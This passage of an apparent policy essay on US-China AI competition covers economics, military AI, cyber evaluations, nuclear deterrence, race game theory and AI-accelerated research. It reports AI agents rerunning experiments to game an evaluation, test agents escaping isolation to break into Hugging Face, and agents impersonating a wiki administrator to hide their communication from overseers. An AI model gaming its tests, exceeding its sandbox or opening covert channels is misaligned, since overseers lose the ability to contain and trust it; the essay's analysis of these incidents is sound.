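Luong argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strengthen each other through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a company releases a model's weights, other developers adapt the model, and the company and its competitors learn from those developers' improvements. In the physical loop, factories use the adapted models and generate data that can't be collected from the internet, which developers use to make better models for the factories.

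A camera that looks for faulty parts needs only a modest vision model, not a frontier system. The model can be trained further on pictures from that production line and run on a computer in the building. Luong cites a position paper in which Nvidia researchers argued that small models could handle most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If they are right, export controls on the best chips will do little to slow this kind of adoption.

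Good evidence supports the digital loop. Developers had published over 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025, many of them outside China. The physical loop is mostly a forecast. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that improved its quality inspections with video data, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This doesn't show that the data improved anyone else's models.

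Sharing the data may be the hardest step. Manufacturers have good reasons to hide their production records from competitors, and China now lets companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them another reason to guard it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The government has set up a national data agency and sharing platforms to address this. Funding is another difficulty, since BOFIT describes the industry's profits as weak and its open-model strategy as dependent on future revenue. China's factories can benefit even if the model developers lose money, but developing new models requires continued funding.

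### From wealth to power

A larger economy gives a government more to tax, spend and lend, but economists disagree about how to turn size into a measure of power. Kang argues that China, with four times the American population, could match the United States with a quarter of the American income per person. Ding prefers measures that also count efficiency, because a poor country with many people has to spend much of its output on their basic needs. One such measure multiplies total output by output per person. China's output is about 65% of America's at market exchange rates and its output per person about 16%, so by this measure it has roughly a tenth of American power. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises the result to about 40%. Because the result changes fourfold with the choice of exchange rate, the measure is of little use for estimating how many percentage points of AI-driven growth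 would shift the balance.

Total wealth also doesn't measure the power that comes from controlling something other countries need. Magnets and batteries are a small part of China's economy, yet Rhodium Group thinks Beijing could use its control of them and of critical raw materials to sharply limit American production of robots and self-driving cars. The United States has similar leverage through advanced chips. Even if the leading-sector theory is a poor guide to which country grows richest, it may still be right that dominating one industry lets a government put pressure on other countries.

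## The argument that AI leadership brings military power

A country that grows rich from AI can buy more weapons, but many officials also expect AI to make their armed forces more effective directly. Their argument assumes that AI improves tasks that decide wars, that the country with the best civilian systems can turn them into military ones, and that rivals cannot offset the gain. But if civilian AI converts easily to military use, it is hard to believe that rivals will stay behind, because when one army can adapt a commercial product, others usually can too.

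### Intelligence, planning and autonomous weapons

The best-established military use of AI is sorting information. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses image recognition to pick out vehicles and buildings in drone footage that analysts would otherwise watch by eye. It now also combines data from many sensors and suggests targets. CSET reported in 2024 that an American army corps using it in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Staff in an exercise don't face attacks or radio jamming, and 20 people have less time to check each target, but even a fraction of that reduction in staff would matter in a war.

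The evidence on planning is much thinner. Language models can summarise reports and draft options for a commander, but the quality of a plan becomes clear only in battle. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes this point in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that military forecasts mostly concern events with no real test data, so officers will struggle to tell whether an AI's predictions are better than their own or badly misleading.

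Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human instruction. Many weapons partly meet this definition. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, onboard software can keep the drone flying at a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It runs on a small, cheap chip, so an army can get most of this benefit without a frontier system.

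In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested that swarms of cheap, networked machines could make a few expensive ships and aircraft vulnerable. Rich countries have preferred quality to quantity since the Second World War, and AI might reverse that. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so its factories could matter more than American AI models in a war where quantity is an advantage.

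### From civilian models to military systems

Whether a lead in civilian AI becomes a military lead depends on what kind of AI armies will need. According to Horowitz, military AI will spread quickly if it is similar to commercial AI, and slowly if its most important uses have no civilian counterpart. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants everywhere wanted to ship goods, so European armies could all move troops by rail. Stealth aircraft have spread slowly. If military AI follows that pattern, the first country to build it will keep its advantage for longer.

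Software that coordinates a battle across ships, aircraft and satellites has no obvious commercial equivalent. It also has to work while an enemy feeds it false data, and it may depend on classified components. A country that leads in this kind of AI could stay ahead, but the best chatbot companies would give it only part of what it needed. Companies can also refuse some military work, and in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on how its models could be used.

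Image recognition and language models are much closer to commercial products, which rivals can get. In 2024, Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama model.

Keeping a model closed prevents rivals from downloading its weights, but they may still be able to steal them. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, writes in the Perry World House volume that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing weights. He expects other countries to remain close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. If he is right, the American advantage that could last in a war is having more chips, which would let US forces run many more AI agents at once.

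### Why inventing a technology is not enough

Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but did not get the most from it. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it treated carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realized that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield with its own striking power. Even after everyone understood this, carriers remained hard to use. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and by 2018, after two decades of work on carrier operations, China was only beginning to become competent.

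Horowitz explains such differences with what he calls adoption capacity theory. An armed force can adopt a new technology more easily if it costs little per unit, has a commercial version and requires little organisational change. Organisational change is often the hardest part, because a technology may threaten the jobs that carry the most prestige and lead to promotion. Maven was easy to accept because few ambitious officers wanted to watch drone video. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could land on a carrier by itself, was much harder for the US Navy to accept because pilots have high status there. The Navy chose instead to fund a refuelling drone that supports piloted aircraft.

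The leading power has the most to lose from a disruptive technology because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting. In 1940 Germany's opponents also had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better method of using them together. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which does one task, and his guesses about the pace of progress are now out of date. His argument about organisations has held up better, because a frontier system can write a new targeting program overnight but can't change which officers a military promotes.

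AI might still shorten the delay. Brundage expects procurement rules and a preference for human control to slow military adoption at first, but thinks competition will make waiting intolerable. Fearon is more doubtful. He writes that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small decisions on which their interests conflict. The war in Ukraine suggests that an army under attack can make such decisions quickly. Neither the United States nor China is under that pressure, and China's army has not fought a major war since 1979.

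### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon's spending requests have grown far beyond the $1.8 billion it sought for AI in 2024. For the 2026 fiscal year it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, more than half of it for aircraft. That was a little over 1% of the roughly $1 trillion the administration wanted for defence. For 2027 it asked for more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. These totals don't show how much the United States spends on military AI, because they cover airframes, boats and engines as well as software, and because Congress has to approve the requests.

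Money hasn't always produced weapons on schedule. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). By Horowitz's account of promotion, a separate command could help by giving drone specialists a career that doesn't depend on pilots' approval, but it could also become one more office competing for the same money.

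China announced a defence budget of about 1.9 trillion yuan ($275 billion) for 2026, and outside estimates of its real spending are higher. China publishes no figure for military AI. In 2021, CSET estimated from procurement records that the People's Liberation Army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on it, roughly as much as the Pentagon at the time. That estimate left out secret contracts and is too old to show which country spends more now. Chinese doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from logistics to command. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly beside fighters, though it did not show how well Chinese forces can use them.

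### What the British cyber test found

Frontier systems have an obvious military use in cyber operations, because breaking into a network mostly involves reading and writing code. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. In the spring, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a much weaker test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

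Some of the test conditions also made the task easier for the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and that automated protection was running but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and tidy, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Old systems often make a real network easier to enter, so leaving them out may have made this one harder to enter.

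The result is strong evidence that expert hacking is becoming cheap. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Major powers could already break into company networks, but they had a limited number of people who could do it. A state with these models and enough chips could attack many more targets at once.

In a war, attackers would also have to get past alert defenders, keep their access hidden until the fighting began and do damage that took more than a few days to repair. AISI tested none of these. OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra has reached its "Critical" threshold, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6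 Sol, and none at the highest level.

Attackers don't need the best models to benefit from AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, partly with cheap open models. A rival can also pay to use the leader's own system. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in alarming its readers, but its finding that both American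 and Chinese models can do meaningful offensive work is consistent with the NCSC's account.

AI also helps defenders. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon still expects attackers to gain more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can fail a hundred times and keep trying, while an automated defence that wrongly shuts down a hospital or power station causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A country with a few months' lead could repair its own systems before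 rivals had equally good tools, but only if the owners of those systems installed the repairs.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the premise that rivals cannot offset the military gain from AI. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. States protect that ability by hiding weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find these weapons for an attacker to destroy, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. Either capability would nearly give the state that had it a decisive strategic advantage.

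Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden cache at nearly the same moment, with thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as planned. Nobody can rehearse such an attack in real conditions, so even a very capable AI would have no sound way to estimate the chance of success. A leader who ordered the attack would be risking whole cities on that estimate.

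The defender also has many cheap ways to respond. It can deploy more decoys, isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders with codes printed on paper. It could keep missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships, or hide warheads on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country. American work on missile defence already appears to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

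Fearon uses North Korea to show how much a small arsenal can do. Its economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker, so faster economic growth or better drones won't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

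This reply is weakest on timing, because Fearon assumes that a threatened state will notice the danger and have time to build countermeasures. Brundage argues in the same volume that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. China would have more reason to worry than Russia, because it has roughly 600 warheads and Russia has several thousand. But software can only interpret what sensors detect, and seawater blocks most light and radio waves. A country would have to install a lot of new equipment before better AI could reliably find submarines, and its rivals would probably see some of that work.

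On balance, Fearon's argument about deliberate first strikes is convincing, but he accepts that states may build new and dangerous weapons to restore their confidence. Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. A state that felt it was falling behind might also let a computer decide when to launch, and they see the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not bind the other nuclear powers. The *Texas National Security Review* roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as armed forces gain experience with it.

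Nuclear deterrence makes an invasion of China or the United States extremely unlikely, but it is less effective against a blockade of Taiwan or a clash over a reef, which could remain below the nuclear level. AI that finds ships faster or guides more drones could determine who wins a limited conflict like that. The military argument is much stronger for advantages in limited conflicts than for dominance over another nuclear power.

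### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Governments began trying to agree on limits for autonomous weapons long before current AI models existed. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, a UN conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The chair, Julien Thöni, said 128 states had taken part, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

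The conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The opponents are large arms producers, and a treaty without them would not bind several of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

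The drafters will also have to decide how much human control is enough. A rule that bans only weapons that choose their own targets would allow the Ukrainian drones that follow a target after losing contact with the pilot. Inspectors would then have to tell the two kinds apart. Horowitz points out that the Reaper, a large, remotely piloted American drone, would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it. A country could comply with such a treaty in peacetime and break it with a software update when a war began.

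## The argument for reaching the most advanced AI first, and the case against racing

The argument for racing is that the first country to build the most advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, a bigger advantage than faster growth or better drones, which rivals could live with. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. He expected AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, after which progress would be so fast that a lead of months could become decisive. He argued that the United States had to win because an authoritarian government that reached that point first could make its rule permanent.

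Aschenbrenner also responded to worries about safety, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it (quoted in Rendall and colleagues) by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Having a powerful technology first doesn't guarantee a decisive advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, yet Stalin blockaded West Berlin during that period. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another war in Europe. The case for racing therefore requires AI to differ from the bomb, either because a lead in AI would help the leader get further ahead or because the leader could use that lead without fighting a war.

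### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Some evidence now supports the weaker claim that AI already helps people build better AI much faster.

The most important evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025,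 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have found what it was hoping to find, since its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

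Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling is real. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability comes from training compute and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow to between four and nine times its original level. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's rough guess to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

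The calculation also gives a reason for caution. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, and the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold that pace. Cotra thinks it may well grow, since better models will help more. If it does, a simple extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would rule this out, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

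*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test that Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still could not fully match the human method.

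These results are compatible because a model can make a researcher faster without being able to replace one. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. A computer can time a script, so people can tell immediately whether a change worked. Models do much worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

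The weak form of the first premise is therefore probably true, but the strong form is unproven. That could change quickly, since Owen and Bye themselves describe progress as exceptionally fast. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

Even the weak form matters for a race. If one laboratory is three months ahead and everyone's progress doubles in speed, the follower is still three months behind, but those three months now contain what used to be six months of progress. For the gap to grow much further, the leader would have to speed up well before the follower. METR studied a single company, so its assessment can't show whether that is happening.

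### How a lead disappears

Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's main ideas despite wartime secrecy and the guarded site at Los Alamos. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even with security like that of Los Alamos, rival AI teams would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on having months to spare. Today's AI companies are also less well protected than Los Alamos was, if Brundage is right about how easily a state could steal their models' weights.

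A stolen model stops improving on the day of the theft, so in a period of rapid progress it would soon be out of date. But the thief could use it for research, as far as their supply of chips allowed.

A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing it. It asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. The copy usually remains weaker than the original. The leader can close suspicious accounts, but it can't keep the answers secret while selling the model to millions of people. Keeping its best model in-house would prevent distillation, but the leader would lose the revenue that funds the next one.

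Publishing a model's weights gives the whole model away at once. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, so for now American companies have more to gain from Chinese weights than Chinese companies have from American ones. Open-weight models still reduce the leading country's power over other countries, because a country that the United States cuts off can download a model only months behind the best.

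Slow adoption has a similar effect, because a rival has time to build an equivalent model while an army or an economy is still absorbing the new one. Ding's and Horowitz's arguments about organisations are therefore relevant to the race. A lead in chips would last longest, since data centres have to be physically built, so the second premise is more plausible for a lead in hardware than for a lead in ideas.

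### What the winner would do

Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable, because superintelligence could strengthen coercion and manipulation. But they argue that an American monopoly on it could also empower a dictator in the United States. American courts and elections are checks designed for leaders who need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and a leader with superintelligent AI might need far fewer of both.

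They also doubt that China would wait while the United States built such a system. Washington would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Finally, the plan depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out how much safety a leader can choose and still win. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works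 with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At zero enmity, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while at an enmity of 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

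If the United States has a capability of 0.8, China has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, the American lead is 0.2. American safety then ends up at 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the United States starts with complete safety, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. China can beat that with a safety level just under 0.8, which gives it a payoff of nearly 0.8. Letting the United States win would give it only 0.5, so China cuts its precautions and goes ahead. The United States then cuts its own, and so on, until American safety falls to 0.4. China would then need a safety level below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of just under 0.2, while staying behind gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

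| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk from 60% to 20%, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a big lead improves safety. But if the effort to double the lead also doubles enmity, the risk returns to 60%. An export control that slows China down but also angers it may or may not reduce the risk on balance.

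The lead in the formula is also the lead over the next team, whatever its country. A lead of months over China doesn't let Anthropic or OpenAI slow down safely if another Californian company is only weeks behind. The American lead over China would provide time for safety work only if the leading American companies slowed down together.

Knowing more about competitors can increase the risk of an AI disaster. For two teams with *µ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains less, on average, from taking fewer safety precautions. The average risk is about 42% if both teams know both capabilities, and about 56% if each team knows only its own.

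The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on these scales. The direction of the results depends on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high *µ*), leads tend to be large compared with anything a team could gain by being reckless, so the danger falls. The model also has one finish line and one winner. If AI turns out to be more like electricity, second place is still worth having, and teams have less reason to take risks.

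All the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Real governments and companies disagree about the danger, and one that considers it imaginary will skimp on precautions even with a large lead. Hatz explains that in the later model by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety research sometimes raises the total risk because it encourages teams to deploy less mature systems sooner.

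### Being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control

The first of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues identify is that the United States might lose a race to superintelligence, since at most one country can win and an American sprint could draw China in.

The second danger is war arising from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten another. A data centre that Washington regards as a precaution may look to Beijing like the start of an attempt to disarm China. AI makes the dilemma especially bad because states can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Each side may enter a crisis expecting to win, because it overestimates its own strength or has hidden access to the other's networks. A state that expects to fall behind permanently also has a reason to fight early. Taiwan, with its chip plants, is the obvious place for such a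 war to start.

Rendall and colleagues don't think a preventive war is likely at present. Leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. This may change, because governments will find superintelligence harder to dismiss as public evidence grows that AI is accelerating its own development. The United States has also risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

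The third danger is that nobody would control the winning system. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and a capable model may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a model does much more easily than why it does it. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Racing makes the danger worse by leaving less time for safety research and giving companies a reason to keep problems secret.

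In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

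The break-in is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own agents, but much weaker evidence that AI will try to take power. The test was of skill at breaking into computers, and trying to learn a score is very different from planning to escape human control. The break-in also doesn't show that competition with China caused the failure. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the real problems, including disclosure. In another incident Moody describes, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator by replacing one letter of the name with a Cyrillic lookalike. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

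### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a race without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to reach superintelligence alone would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. If every government believed this, none would try. The idea has the advantage of relying on fear instead of trust. Data centres are also vulnerable to attack, and Iran has already targeted some with drones (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

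Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal must change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres in China or the United States would be attacks on a nuclear power, a much graver step than hitting a commercial site in a smaller country.

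Timing also weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. To stop a superintelligence project, it would have to attack first, relying on spies' reports about a training run that might be for an ordinary commercial model. If progress were as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a government that waited for certainty could act too late. A policy of early sabotage would also give each side a constant reason to break into the other's networks, and either side might mistake a break-in for preparation for war.

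Other scholars would use deterrence to protect data centres. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues in which states threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. Such threats would make war less likely but would do nothing to stop a country from racing.

### The autumn talks and whether anyone could check restraint

The two summits of autumn 2026 produced agreements to talk but very little restraint. Neither government announced a limit on what its companies may build. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and the channel for handling incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries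 should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions that Bessent had announced.

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps, because it works without inspections. If an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, both governments benefit from a quick explanation. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be as hard to check as a treaty on autonomous weapons.

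Inspectors could partly verify a limit on training. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips and measure electricity use. But finding out what the chips are doing would require access to a company's most valuable secrets. METR had unusually good access to an American company that had invited it in, and still could not publish most of its best evidence. Chinese inspectors in California, or American ones in Hangzhou, would probably get less access. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case counting chips would no longer be enough.

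A limit would also have to look fair to the side that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a RAND study that Hatz summarises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Beijing could see a freeze on AI while the United States is ahead much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

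Sharing safety methods requires less of both sides. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Hatz reports Ding's finding from such cases that sharing complex safety technologies requires much more trust, since each side risks revealing sensitive information. Sharing a method for controlling superintelligence would probably require that level of trust, because explaining the method could mean explaining how to build the system.

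## How far ahead the United States is in models and chips

Plans for racing and plans for restraint both depend on how far ahead the United States is. The size of the lead depends on the measure, and China is ahead on some measures. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, but Chinese organisations filed 69.7% of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Patent counts are a poor guide to frontier systems, because a patent on a parking camera counts as much as one on a better way to train language models.

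### What 39 Arena points mean

The most widely reported figure of 2026 comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% (39 divided by 1,464), as many others did.

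The percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every rating and still make the same predictions about who will win a vote. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the same lead would be 8.4%. Only the difference between the ratings matters, and the standard rating formula converts it into an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

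For a 39-point lead, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.0975)), or about 0.56. People should therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 50% if the models were equal.

The formula also allows a fair comparison with the past. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of their contests. In under three years, that share fell to 56%. The Next Web instead compared the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, which come from other tests with different scales.

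Even a correct win rate measures only which answers people like. Both models can handle most everyday requests well, so the vote may depend on tone or layout. If few visitors ask a model to fix a large program, one that can do it will gain little in the ratings over one that can't. Two models with similar Arena ratings may therefore differ greatly on difficult work.

### The lead in months

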